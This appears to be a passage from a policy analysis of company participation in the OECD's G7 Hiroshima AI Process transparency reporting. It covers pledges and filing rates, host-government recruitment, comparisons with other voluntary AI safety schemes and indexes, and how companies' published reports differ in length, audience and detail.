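More of the missing reports may still arrive. The OECD first asked for submissions by 1 September for its next analysis, and in its November update it set a new cut-off of 15 January 2027. But it has added only four reports since it published the main batch of 31 on 2 October, and none came from an organisation that had pledged.

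One plausible reason the first pledges held and the second ones did not is that the first group was smaller. A company that has not filed is easy to identify when the other 12 of 13 have, but does not stand out when 35 are late. Amazon was the last of the 13 for half a year before it filed. The first companies to pledge may also have had their answers partly written already, whereas a start-up that pledged around the time of a launch event in Paris may have opened the questionnaire for the first time that summer.

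### Do host governments recruit the participants?

The country table suggests that companies report because their own government asks them to, a reason that has little to do with customers or reputation. Japan, which started the Hiroshima process, had the most reporters in the first round, and France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, has the most in the second.

The case that government influence encourages participation is fairly strong in Japan. The communications ministry promotes the scheme to companies in its guide for reporting organisations and on a web page, *Reporting Framework*, which advertises the internal benefits that earlier participants described. The ministry also regulates telecoms, and all four groups that run Japan's national mobile networks (NTT, KDDI, SoftBank and Rakuten) reported in the first round. These companies depend on the ministry for radio spectrum, which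 gives them good reason to take part in a scheme it promotes.

In February 2025, three weeks after the framework opened, Japan also launched a Partners' Community of companies and international bodies, whose tasks include encouraging AI developers to report. A partial membership list from CAIDP includes eight of the nine Japanese first-round reporters. But membership can't have caused every report, since Anthropic reported in April 2025 and joined the community that October. Adobe, IBM, Box Japan, Oracle Japan and Palo Alto Networks are members but have never reported.

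France offers something closer to an experiment, because it hosted two launches. The OECD opened the original framework at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and no French organisation reported in that round. It launched version 2.0 in Paris in May 2026, and ten French organisations then took part. Hosting a launch was evidently not enough to bring in French organisations. The second time, France also held the G7 presidency, a public list of pledges included many French names, and Tech7, a grouping of technology trade associations from the G7 countries, ran a launch event.

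The main rival explanation is that the questionnaire had also changed. Version 2.0 was meant to suit smaller firms, and many of the French newcomers are small or specialised companies, such as the legal research firm Jus Mundi. But companies everywhere got the same new form. If it were the main reason the French firms joined, small firms in Italy, Britain and Germany should have joined too. Outside France, nine organisations from five countries reported for the first time, and none was Italian, British or German.

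Other countries fit the theory less well. Italy held the presidency in 2024, when the OECD built and tested the framework, and still has no reporters, although its term ended before there was a reporting round to recruit for. Canada held the presidency in 2025 and had two reporters that year, both from the TELUS group. Its total rose to four only after its term ended. Seven American organisations reported in the first round, and no US presidency explains their participation.

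Domestic recruitment is therefore a likely explanation for the French surge and part of the explanation for the Japanese numbers, but it doesn't account for the American companies. The counts also don't show whether French officials or trade associations did the recruiting. Dated invitations would settle that, as would asking the ten newcomers how they first heard of the scheme. Comparing French companies that received an invitation with similar ones that did not would be even better.

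The next two years will provide an easier test, because the presidency passes to the United States in 2027. If recruitment by the host drives participation, French renewals should fall once France stops asking, and American numbers should rise, provided that the American government promotes the scheme. If most of the French companies renew without being asked, they have found their own reason to take part, even if a ministry or a trade association first recruited them.

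### Signing is easier than publishing

Other voluntary AI schemes have the same gap between what companies promise and what they publish. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (The Star, *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit*, 2024). Their main promise was to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers a company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them.

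The *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, compiles with a panel of outside experts, grades seven of the 16 signatories. Two years after Seoul, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks. The Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed under its old name of Zhipu, had published none, and the institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one. Five out of seven is a much higher rate than that for the 2026 Hiroshima pledges. But it can't be credited to the voluntary promise alone, because these are among the most closely watched AI companies in the world, and American and European laws had begun to require similar documents.

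Checking only whether a company has published a framework is also a lenient test. The institute's reviewers found that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta would all count as having kept their word under this test, but the reviewers also found that they had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if they came close to a danger threshold.

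The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is less demanding. In *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), the signatories reaffirm a "common responsibility" for building advanced AI that is safe, secure and widely available. Six countries and ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but Google and Meta did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the call as too weak. The call sets no deadlines and requires no company to file a report, so there is nothing yet to show whether the signatories have acted on it.

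Companies that sign more commitments do not always report more. Mistral signed in Seoul, pledged a Hiroshima report in May and signed the Paris Call in November, but had not filed a Hiroshima report by the end of that month. Google did not sign the Paris Call but has filed two Hiroshima reports.

### When outsiders keep the score

Two indexes grade AI companies whether or not the companies cooperate. A company that does not take part can still get a bad mark, which makes staying out less comfortable than under the Hiroshima framework, where a company that does not report is just absent.

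The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run from Stanford University, checks how much companies disclose about their main models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. For the first edition, the researchers collected public information themselves and let companies contest the scores. For the second, they asked companies to write their own reports, and 14 did (Stanford CRFM, *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2024). For the third, they contacted 23 companies and scored 13, but only seven of those sent reports, and the team compiled the other six (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

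| Edition | Companies scored | Wrote their own report | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Not asked to | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 was partly real, because companies released previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers had rewritten the indicators and changed which companies the average covered. In 2024 it covered only companies that cooperated, while in 2025 it included six that did not send a report, three of which (Mistral, Midjourney and xAI) had the lowest scores. Some of the decline was real, since some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed a year earlier. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37.

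Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. Writing a report probably raises a company's score a little, because it can supply facts that the researchers would not have found. But companies with more to show are also more willing to write one, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate this selection effect from the benefit of cooperating.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all received middling scores. Wan and colleagues guess that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses.

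The Future of Life Institute publishes an index in which an expert panel gives companies letter grades, and it surveys the companies to fill gaps in the public record. The first edition graded six companies, none higher than a C, according to a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Five of eight companies answered the survey for the winter 2025 edition, Fortune (2025) reported. Five of nine answered for the summer 2026 edition: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai.

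The total held steady, but the group of companies answering changed. xAI had been answering since the first edition and stopped in 2026, so at least one other company must have started. Between those two editions, Meta's overall grade rose, the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, and three companies' grades did not change. Mistral, graded for the first time, came last.

All five companies that answered the 2026 survey outscored all four that did not, although Z.ai beat Alibaba by only a hundredth of a point. Part of the gap arises because answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. Filing a Hiroshima report is another, which gives large developers a small reputational reason to file even if nobody reads the report, since the institute's researchers note whether it exists.

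### Companies pick and choose

Setting the schemes side by side shows how little one kind of participation predicts another.

| Company | Hiroshima, first round | Hiroshima, version 2.0 | Own report for the 2025 transparency index | Answered the 2026 safety index survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
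| Amazon | Yes | Pledged only | Yes | Not graded |
| AI21 Labs | Yes | No | Yes | Not graded |
| Meta | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| IBM | No | No | Yes | Not graded |
| Mistral | No | Pledged only | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No | No |

Only OpenAI, Google and xAI have rows that are all yes or all no. The other rows are mixed, so those companies can't be described as simply open or secretive. IBM is the strongest case against treating a missing Hiroshima report as a bad sign. It has never filed one, but a general dislike of disclosure isn't the reason. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the transparency index, the highest mark in that project's history, and it belongs to the Partners' Community, which is meant to encourage reporting.

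### A share of what?

The participation rate is unknown because nobody knows how many organisations are eligible. The eligibility rules are so broad that a supermarket chain that forecasts demand with machine learning probably qualifies. No government keeps a register of eligible organisations, and the OECD checks eligibility only after it receives a report. The number might be in the hundreds of thousands, in which case 35 reports would represent a participation rate of under 0.1%. Most of these organisations have presumably never considered reporting, so it would be misleading to count them all as refusals.

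It is more useful to measure participation among the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index, which Stanford's researchers chose because they build important models, without regard to the Hiroshima framework. Eleven of them are based in eligible countries, and five of those reported in the first round: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Only three of the 11 have reported so far under version 2.0. The sample is small and leaves out Microsoft, which has reported twice, and Cohere, a Canadian developer that joined in 2026. Still, participation in this group fell while the total number of reports rose. The scheme is becoming broader, but so far it is not drawing in the large developers that stayed out of the first round.

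### What the counts cannot explain

The OECD's list of companies that reported does not show why they did so. KDDI, for example, might have reported to please its regulator, to reassure business customers, or because a manager wanted the company's AI rules in one place, and its entry would look the same. Reporters also differed from non-reporters before the scheme existed. They were mostly large, and many already had policy staff and published documents to draw on. So if reporters turn out to have better safety practices, that alone would not show that reporting improved them.

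A company's absence is just as hard to interpret. Amazon pledged a second report in May 2026 and had not filed it by the end of November. The first report may have brought in no business, lawyers may still be reviewing the second, or the company may be aiming for the January cut-off. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, and finding the right one means asking the companies.

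## What companies say about joining and staying out

Two research teams have asked companies about the Hiroshima framework, and a few companies have published their reasons for joining it. Companies that reported early wrote for different readers, from G7 officials to their own engineers, and many found preparing the report as useful as publishing it. The reasons for staying out are less clear, because many of the recorded complaints come from companies that reported anyway.

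### Whom the researchers asked

*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) describes online interviews with 11 companies in April and May 2025. The three researchers, all at Japanese universities, contacted all 19 organisations that had reported by the end of April. Seven Japanese companies and four American ones (Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI and Google) agreed to talk. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes, usually with the one or two people who had drafted the company's answers, and the researchers skipped questions when time ran out.

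The interviewees spoke for themselves, not their employers, and the researchers promised them anonymity, which probably made them more candid. But people who have just written a report have an interest in believing it was worth writing. For a few companies, the researchers reached only someone at the Japanese branch, who may not have known why headquarters decided to join.

All 11 companies interviewed had at least 250 employees, according to Bogen and colleagues' table of reporting organisations. The eight organisations that the researchers did not manage to interview were all five small and medium-sized ones, Anthropic, TELUS and AI21 Labs. The interviews covered every Japanese organisation that had reported, but none from Europe, Canada, Korea or Israel.

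Most of the interviewees attended a meeting that the researchers held at the University of Tokyo on 3 June 2025. Participants could repeat what they heard there but not who had said it. Officials from the communications ministry and the Cabinet Office also attended, so a telecoms company that disliked the scheme would have had to say so in front of its own regulator. Yoichi Iida, a ministry official who had done much to drive the Hiroshima process, opened the meeting.

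Bogen and colleagues gathered views from beyond the organisations that had reported. They advertised a survey on LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and received 110 responses. This was a convenience sample, made up of whoever was easy to reach, so the respondents do not represent companies in general. Researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. Only 24 organisations worldwide had reported by late November 2025, so at most 24 could have answered the questions reserved for reporters. The team also interviewed people who had helped design the framework, civil society groups, and staff at major developers and deployers. They specifically sought out organisations that knew the framework but had not reported, though they do not say how many they heard from.

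The survey's wording limits what it can show about motives. Bogen and colleagues asked reporters what the incentives were for "organizations" to take part, not why their own employer had joined. They asked people who knew the scheme but had not reported which of its questions or sections might put organisations off. Someone whose employer stayed out because it expected no new business from reporting had no obvious place to say so. Non-reporters' answers therefore probably contain too many complaints about the scheme's questionnaire and too few about the rewards.

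Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had all submitted reports, donate to Brookings, and one member of the team had taken a policy job at Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out. Brookings states that donations did not influence the findings. The team was also fairly critical of large developers and found some of their reports vague about how their policies work in practice, which would be unexpected if it were trying to please donors.

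The OECD has published summaries of participants' feedback, but it runs the scheme and wants it to grow. Its summaries also cover the same early reporters as the work by Ema and colleagues, who presented their results at an OECD workshop in June 2025. Where the two accounts agree, they may be based on the same few conversations.

### Governments and international bodies

Ema and colleagues sorted companies' motives for reporting by intended reader: international bodies, national policymakers, business partners, the general public, and the company's own staff. They did not count how many companies wrote for each group.

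Companies that wrote reports for the G7 and the OECD wanted recognition as leaders in responsible AI and better standing in international policy discussions. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* describes some reports as a "diplomatic signal" of alignment with international norms. A company with these aims presumably needs to show that it follows the code of conduct, but has little reason to add test results or explain why its safeguards are better than a competitor's.

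Some interviewees also hoped that the Hiroshima framework and national laws would cover the same information, so that a company could write its answers once and reuse them. Business representatives have expressed the same wish in public. Paula Goldman, who leads ethical use at Salesforce, wrote for the OECD in July 2026 that regulatory fragmentation was a main hurdle to adopting AI responsibly. Business at OECD (2025), the committee through which business groups advise the organisation, argued that compatible rules help companies that operate in several countries. In that statement, issued on 14 April 2025, the day before the first reporting deadline, the committee called the framework "a promising potential tool". It stressed that each organisation could decide for itself whether to take part, and it did not urge its members to report.

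Companies that wrote for national governments wanted the trust of ministries, regulators and legislators. They used their reports to explain who in the company is responsible for AI risk and how the company manages that risk. They hoped to influence future rules and to show that they were ready for them.

In a press release, the chief executive of OpenText, a Canadian data management company, also described joining as a way to influence the emerging global framework, and as an extension of the company's work on governing data (OpenText, 2026). The release came out on 29 May 2026, the same day the OECD listed OpenText among the organisations that had promised to report. The OECD dates the first batch of reports under version 2.0 to June and later, so OpenText apparently announced that it had joined before publishing any answers. A company that mainly wants to be seen supporting the scheme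 can get much of that recognition just by pledging to report.

The chance to influence the scheme is a weak reason to report, because companies can influence it without reporting. Meta and Mistral contributed to the first questionnaire but did not fill it in.

### Business customers

Companies that sell to other businesses often wrote for clients and technical partners. They hoped a report would help customers assess them as suppliers and clarify which risks each side has to manage. According to Ema and colleagues, these reports tend to be more technical, with material on development, testing and safeguards that engineers or compliance officers can use.

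However, these companies often share such information privately with their clients, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, a summary of the first 19 reports. Ema and colleagues found that such companies may have documents ready for clients but are less used to explaining themselves to the general public. For them, a public report can mean rewriting existing material for people who will never be their customers.

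Salesforce makes the strongest public claim about customers. In the OECD's *Building a responsible AI future*, the company wrote that enterprise customers require trust and responsibility when they adopt AI, and that it had clear evidence from customers that testing products for bias, privacy and truthfulness benefits the business. Both statements are plausible, but they concern the products and the testing. Salesforce did not mention any customer that had asked for its Hiroshima report or chosen Salesforce because of it.

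### The public, investors and future employees

Other companies wrote for consumers, students, shareholders and civil society groups. They wanted public trust and a better brand, so they tried to keep the text readable and explained abstract ideas with familiar examples. The Tokyo researchers list students looking for jobs among the readers, and Bogen and colleagues mention prospective employees, whom AI companies compete hard to recruit.

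One document cannot easily serve both these readers and a customer's security team. A student will give up on a long account of access controls, while the security team will learn nothing from a paragraph about the company's commitment to ethical AI. Ema and colleagues think the reports vary in length and depth partly because they were written for different readers. Two reports may therefore be hard to compare because one company wrote for officials and the other for engineers, even if neither was evasive.

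Interviewees mentioned investor interest mainly as something they hoped for. One said that if shareholders and institutional investors came to recognise and value the framework, this could strongly motivate companies. This implies that the interviewee did not think investors valued it yet.

### The company's own staff

Many of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed said that preparing the report had helped their company internally, even when they had written it for outsiders.

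The benefit comes from having to agree on an answer. A question about how a company handles AI incidents, for example, may need input from the engineers who notice a fault, the lawyers who decide whom to notify, and the executive who can withdraw the product. If they have never settled who makes the decision, they will discover this when they try to write the answer together. The Tokyo researchers add, in a shorter account for the OECD, that the departments also had to agree on terms.

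Agreeing on terms matters because a word like "safety" can easily mean one thing to the people who train a model and another to those who run a telephone network. But companies seem to have agreed on terms only internally. Ema and colleagues found that companies still used "safety", "quality" and "transparency" in different senses across the published reports.

Bogen and colleagues add that the process can help a company find gaps in its governance and bring scattered policies together. According to the OECD, participants also used it to compare their practices with those of other companies. *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito's longer analysis of the first 20 reports for the OECD, also stresses internal benefits, in a passage that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications quotes.

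Several participants told the OECD that they had not expected this internal value. If they did not expect it, it cannot be why they joined, though it could be a reason to come back. Nine of the 11 companies in the Tokyo interviews have filed again under version 2.0, all except SoftBank and Preferred Networks. So have five of the eight companies that were not interviewed. The groups are too small to compare, but filing a second report takes some work, so it may be better evidence that a company values reporting than praise in an interview.

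Companies that have never reported may therefore underestimate what they would gain. The OECD did little to correct this at the start. Its invitation to the first round, *Complete the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework by 15 April 2025* (2025), listed three reasons to participate: contributing to global transparency, sharing how the company manages risk, and learning from peers. The first two mainly benefit others, and a company can do the third largely without submitting a report, by reading what its peers have published. The list did not mention coordination between departments, the benefit that participants later praised most.

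Even a company that expects the internal benefit has only an indirect reason to publish, because its departments can answer and discuss the questionnaire privately. A public deadline may get busy departments to reply, and Bogen and colleagues think the report can serve as this kind of "forcing function" for companies with mature processes. But a board or a large customer can also set a deadline.

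The companies that found the form easy probably gained least from it. Some interviewees answered mainly by rearranging information that was already public, while others had to collect new data and write additional documents. Reusing public information takes little time, but it is unlikely to reveal internal problems, such as two departments disagreeing about who is in charge.

### Has reporting changed any company's policies?

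Neither research team, nor the OECD in its summaries, names a policy that a company adopted, tightened or dropped because of reporting, although clearer roles and newly discovered gaps ought to change how a company manages AI risk.

Bogen and colleagues asked respondents from reporting organisations whether completing the form had helped change internal policy, with the options "yes", "maybe" and "no". They asked anyone who said yes to elaborate, but published neither a tally of the answers nor an example of a change. So few people could have answered that a tally might have meant little, but even one example would have been useful.

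Salesforce has given the fullest public account of its governance in connection with the framework, and most of the dates it gives are earlier than its report. In the OECD post, the company describes an advisory council on ethical use and principles for trusted AI, both from 2018, and says it extended the principles to generative AI in 2023. It also lists several committees that review AI products. It does not say that it created or changed any of these because of the Hiroshima questionnaire.

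A fairly simple example could convincingly show that reporting changed a company's practices. A company might write that it had no procedure for withdrawing a faulty model, noticed this while answering the question on incidents, and adopted one two months later. Companies may have such examples but prefer not to share them, because they would have to admit the earlier gap. Or the process may mostly help staff understand the rules they already have. That would still be useful to a company, but it would make the framework more a tool for documentation than for safety.

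### Not knowing what to write

Many of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed had trouble telling what a question was for or how much detail it required. They did not know whether to describe a particular model or the whole company's policy. Some worked for companies that both build AI and use other firms' systems, and could not tell which role to write about. Several found the questionnaire too long and said its questions overlapped.

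The OECD had heard similar complaints before the launch. According to Digital Policy Alert, organisations in the 2024 pilot asked it to merge repetitive questions, clarify the instructions and explain key terms. The G7 planned to act on this feedback, but the same objections came up the next year. Version 2.0, with its role tags and tick-boxes, is a more serious attempt to address them.

Some interviewees liked the OECD's vague definition of "advanced AI systems" because it was broad enough to let them report on small language models, AI agents, or products built from models that anyone can download. A sharper definition would have made it clearer what companies should write, but it might also have excluded some of them.

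The first companies to report also had no earlier reports to copy. Newcomers can now see how similar companies answered, which should save them some time. But a manager who reads Microsoft's 60-page report first may decide not to take part.

### Staff time

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that completing the report takes three to four hours, with a proviso about internal coordination. Four hours is less than eight minutes for each of the final version's 31 numbered questions, including follow-up questions, which might be enough time to paste in text that lawyers have already approved.

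Several of the Japanese companies told Ema and colleagues that explaining the process to the relevant departments and coordinating them was a significant challenge. The meetings take up staff time but also clarify responsibilities, so a company can't easily cut them without losing part of the benefit. Neither research team published figures for the hours companies spent, so the total is unknown.

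Companies also have to repeat the reporting work for each update, and some interviewees were unsure whether a year was the right interval. A yearly report can be out of date for months, but each extra update means another round of questions to the same departments.

Time is unlikely to be the only reason the largest companies stay out. *Unmitigated?* (2026), an exploratory study of the world's 100 largest companies, found that 71 of them already publish at least some measures against AI risks. Those in eligible countries could start their reports from that material, as some of the Tokyo interviewees did. Yet only 44 organisations of any size have filed a Hiroshima report.

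### Small companies

Bogen and colleagues heard from stakeholders that small and medium-sized companies may lack the staff and policy knowledge to complete the process, even when they want to. In a very small start-up, the person who fills in the form would probably have to put off work on the product to do it.

Some small companies also lack the information, because they build on someone else's model. In narrow parts of the market, the relevant facts may be spread across clients and partners. More staff time would not help much, because the firm would have to get the answers from a supplier that may not want to give them. The role tags in version 2.0 help more with this problem than with the shortage of staff.

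The record of pledges fits the idea that many small firms want to take part but cannot. Most of the newcomers that pledged in May 2026, many of them small French companies, had not filed six months later. They knew about the scheme and had publicly said they wanted to join, so lack of time or information is a more likely explanation than lack of interest. Both research teams had finished their work before the pledges, however, and could not ask these newcomers why they had not filed.

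Few very small organisations reported in the first round, and Bogen and colleagues saw some of their reports as a chance to advertise expertise in compliance. Such advertising helps a consultancy that sells advice on AI rules, but not a start-up that makes translation software.

### Companies that think the scheme is for someone else

Several interviewees told Ema and colleagues that people inside and outside their organisations did not yet understand the framework's significance. Poor understanding outside the company reduces the reward for taking part. Inside, it makes the form harder to complete, because an employee who asks the security team for two days' work has to explain what the OECD will do with it.

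Bogen and colleagues report that about half of the survey respondents said they were familiar with the framework but did not know it in detail. They recruited respondents through professional networks concerned with AI, so awareness is presumably much lower among ordinary businesses that use AI.

Hearing about the scheme is not always enough to make a company join. Some specialised companies that might have benefited saw it as a forum for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other firms build products on. They had some reason to think so, since Business at OECD described the framework as "aimed specifically at organizations developing the most advanced AI systems", and the OECD's own invitation began by addressing organisations that develop advanced AI. A bank that uses AI to screen loan applications could have read both texts and concluded that it was not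 expected to report.

Lack of awareness cannot explain every absence. Of the 17 organisations that Ema and colleagues list as contributors to the first questionnaire, nine did not report in the first round. Some of the nine, such as the French testing laboratory LNE and the nonprofit SaferAI, had little to report. But Meta, Mistral, Databricks, OpenText and the Italian companies iGenius and Leonardo develop or sell AI, and they had known about the questions before almost anyone else. OpenText and Mistral later pledged to report under version 2.0. Neither research team gives these six companies' reasons for not reporting, which would be more informative than the reasons of firms that had never heard of the scheme.

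### Fear of looking bad

In economic models of disclosure, the firms that stay silent are those with something to hide. Interviews are a poor way to find them, because a manager can comfortably blame a confusing form or a lack of time but is unlikely to tell a researcher that the company's safeguards would have looked weak in print. Neither research team quotes anyone who gave that reason.

The available evidence is indirect. According to Digital Policy Alert, organisations in the 2024 pilot worried about how others would use and share their answers, and especially about keeping sensitive information confidential. This worry is reasonable, since a detailed description of how a company guards its model could help someone steal it. But a company with no serious safeguards can also cite confidentiality as its reason for saying nothing.

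Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies may be reluctant to support closer comparison between reports if it would expose gaps relative to their peers, though they do not attribute this view to any company. At a meeting in Tokyo, some participants objected strongly when Ema and colleagues showed them a sample ranking, and some stakeholders wanted a culture in which no organisation suffers for taking part. Most of the interviewees at that meeting had published a report only weeks before. If even they were nervous about comparison, companies that have not published a report are probably more nervous.

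*Unmitigated?* points out that version 2.0 of the questionnaire does not ask companies which AI risks they face, or which safeguard deals with which risk. A company could therefore describe its risk management process at length without naming a single risk, which may reassure a nervous legal department. But customers need to know about particular risks to judge, for example, whether a product is safe to use with medical records, so the omission also makes the report less useful to the readers many companies hope to impress.

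### Supporters whose companies cannot report

Some companies stay out because they are not eligible to report. The Hiroshima process's Friends Group, made up of governments that support its principles, had grown to 57 countries and one region by January 2026. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 of these countries whose organisations do not meet the OECD's rules for reporting: Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Bulgarian, Croatian and Cypriot organisations may qualify after all, because the European Union adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Indonesia and Thailand are in the process of joining the OECD.

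The exclusion matters most for countries with a sizeable AI industry, such as the United Arab Emirates. It also looks odd for a government to endorse the principles while its companies cannot report on how they apply them. But the exclusion explains little of the low participation overall. Reports have come from only 11 countries. In at least 33 of the 44 other countries in the Friends Group, companies are free to report but none has.

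## What the published reports show about companies' motives

Managers asked by a researcher why their company reported can give the most flattering reason. The reports themselves are a different kind of evidence. The first Hiroshima questionnaire consisted mostly of blank text boxes, so each company had to decide what was worth writing, and its choices give some idea of whom it wanted to impress.

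A company that describes access controls and security certificates is probably writing for customers' security teams. In OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the answer about working with others against systemic risks begins with child protection and election integrity and ends with government partnerships. A legislator might care a great deal about OpenAI's rules on political campaigning, which are of little use to a bank choosing a chatbot.

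Omissions can also be informative, especially when other companies found the same question easy to answer, but it is easy to read too much into them. A company may answer with a link because it has something to hide or because its lawyers want only one official version of each policy, and the answer looks the same either way. Vague answers also reveal little about motive when the questions themselves were vague. Bogen and colleagues point out that many questions asked whether an organisation did something, but not how. On privacy, for example, companies tended to confirm that they had a policy but gave few details on matters such as how they remove personal information from training data.

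Comparing a company's Hiroshima report with its other publications gives some indication of its motives. If the report is brief but another document is detailed, the company is probably not hiding the information, and may just not expect important readers to look at the report. This comparison isn't possible for companies that never reported.

### How the first 24 reports differ

Half of the first 24 reports were 17 pages or shorter, going by Bogen and colleagues' table. Company size explains little of the variation in length. MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, wrote 22 pages, while Anthropic wrote 10. TELUS Digital wrote the second-longest report, at 43 pages, even though it answered some questions "not applicable".

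Nationality is a better guide to a report's length. All nine Japanese reports were 18 pages or shorter, while five of the six large American companies wrote at least 23 pages. This fits the idea that some Japanese companies reported because their government wanted them to, since a company can satisfy a ministry by completing the form without writing at length. However, the Japanese companies were probably writing in a second language, and some have few AI models of their own to describe, so the difference in length is only weak evidence about their motives.

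About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents. Some companies linked to extra detail, while others gave links instead of an answer. Large firms that had already published a lot tended to link the most. Small firms more often wrote out their answers in full, perhaps because they had nothing to link to.

In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), more than 30 of the 39 answers only direct the reader to other pages, mostly sections of the company's online Transparency Hub. Anthropic says in one answer that it updates the hub with each model release. A customer who today follows a reference in the April 2025 report may therefore find newer text, and will struggle to hold Anthropic to the old version.

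Secrecy is a poor explanation for why Anthropic's Hiroshima report is so short. Every three to six months, the company publishes a separate report on the risks of its models. The August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages and revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic is evidently willing to write about risk at length, but it did not put the same effort into the Hiroshima form.

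Companies described red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its flaws, but Bogen and colleagues found that they rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. Most also didn't distinguish what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. This makes a company look better without any extra work, since a pilot project described in the present tense sounds like an established practice. It also makes the report safer to publish, because readers cannot show that a company has broken a promise if it never made clear what it was doing.

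Thirteen of the 24 organisations described practices across the whole company, another ten combined this with material on particular models, and only one wrote mainly about specific models. Customers usually buy a particular product, so a company-wide description leaves out much of what they need to know.

Companies are just as vague in documents that investors read. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski (2026) used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. In 2025, 41.2% of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% included anything substantive about it. Only seven of all the reports, which date back to 2020, disclosed that AI had caused harm. The classifications agreed only moderately with those of human readers, so the 4.3% is approximate. Still, the gap between 41.2% and 4.3% is large enough to suggest that much of the vagueness in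 Hiroshima reports comes from ordinary corporate caution, which a better questionnaire could reduce but probably not remove.

### Different companies, different readers

The developers of large general-purpose models relied heavily on their own published frameworks and system cards (documents that describe a model and its test results). Bogen and colleagues suggest that the companies under the most public scrutiny may give less detail than they could because they prefer to manage what they disclose through documents they control. Legal caution is a likely reason, since lawyers have already approved the existing documents and a journalist or an opposing lawyer could quote anything new.

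Technology companies that sell to other businesses described their safety teams and automated testing in detail, as one would expect of reports written for clients.

Telecoms operators and IT services firms mostly explained how AI fits into their existing ethics committees, security rules and legal reviews. They wrote little about risks specific to the most advanced AI. KDDI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) follows this pattern, and its references suggest that it may have been written more for Japanese officials than for foreign customers. To support its answers on staff training and research, KDDI cites a document on the website of its regulator, the communications ministry. That document and several of the other sources it cites are available only in Japanese, so most foreign customers cannot easily use them.

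Some small firms wrote reports that resembled audits and cited many technical standards, which made the firms look more mature than their size would suggest. Others used the report to advertise. Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees, used the phrase "I recommend to my clients" in eight answers of its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), although the questions asked what the organisation itself did. The report also lists the consultant's teaching posts, published articles and memberships of professional networks, which would mainly interest prospective clients.

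Many organisations also wrote with regulators in mind. Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that companies emphasised European legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Data Privacy and AI bases its whole classification of risks on the EU's AI Act, and KDDI lists the Act after the Japanese government's guidelines among the rules it considers. Some of these references may just come from text the companies had already prepared for other purposes.

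### Four answers to one question

The first questionnaire asked each organisation how it tests whether a model or system is ready to leave development. Almost any customer would want to know this, but the answers from four of the first organisations to report are very hard to compare.

| Organisation | Pages in report | Answer on testing | What a customer still has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30 | Before the launch of GPT-4o, more than 100 outside testers with backgrounds in 29 countries tried to find its flaws. Government institutes and independent laboratories also test models. | What did they find, and what did OpenAI change? |
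| Anthropic | 10 | See the section on internal and external risk assessments in the Transparency Hub. | Everything, unless the customer follows the reference. |
| KDDI | 17 | Internal auditors conduct interviews based on a risk checklist from the planning phase. Outside experts advise as needed. | Does anyone try to break the finished system? |
| Data Privacy and AI | 9 | The firm is a consultancy and refers to another company's testing tool. | Has the consultant used the tool, and how well does it work? |

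OpenAI's answer is the most informative. It reports that more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, worked on successive versions of GPT-4o for several months. A false claim would be risky, because the testers could contradict it. But these figures only measure effort, and a customer cannot tell from them how safe the model was when the testing ended. The example was also almost a year old, since OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024.

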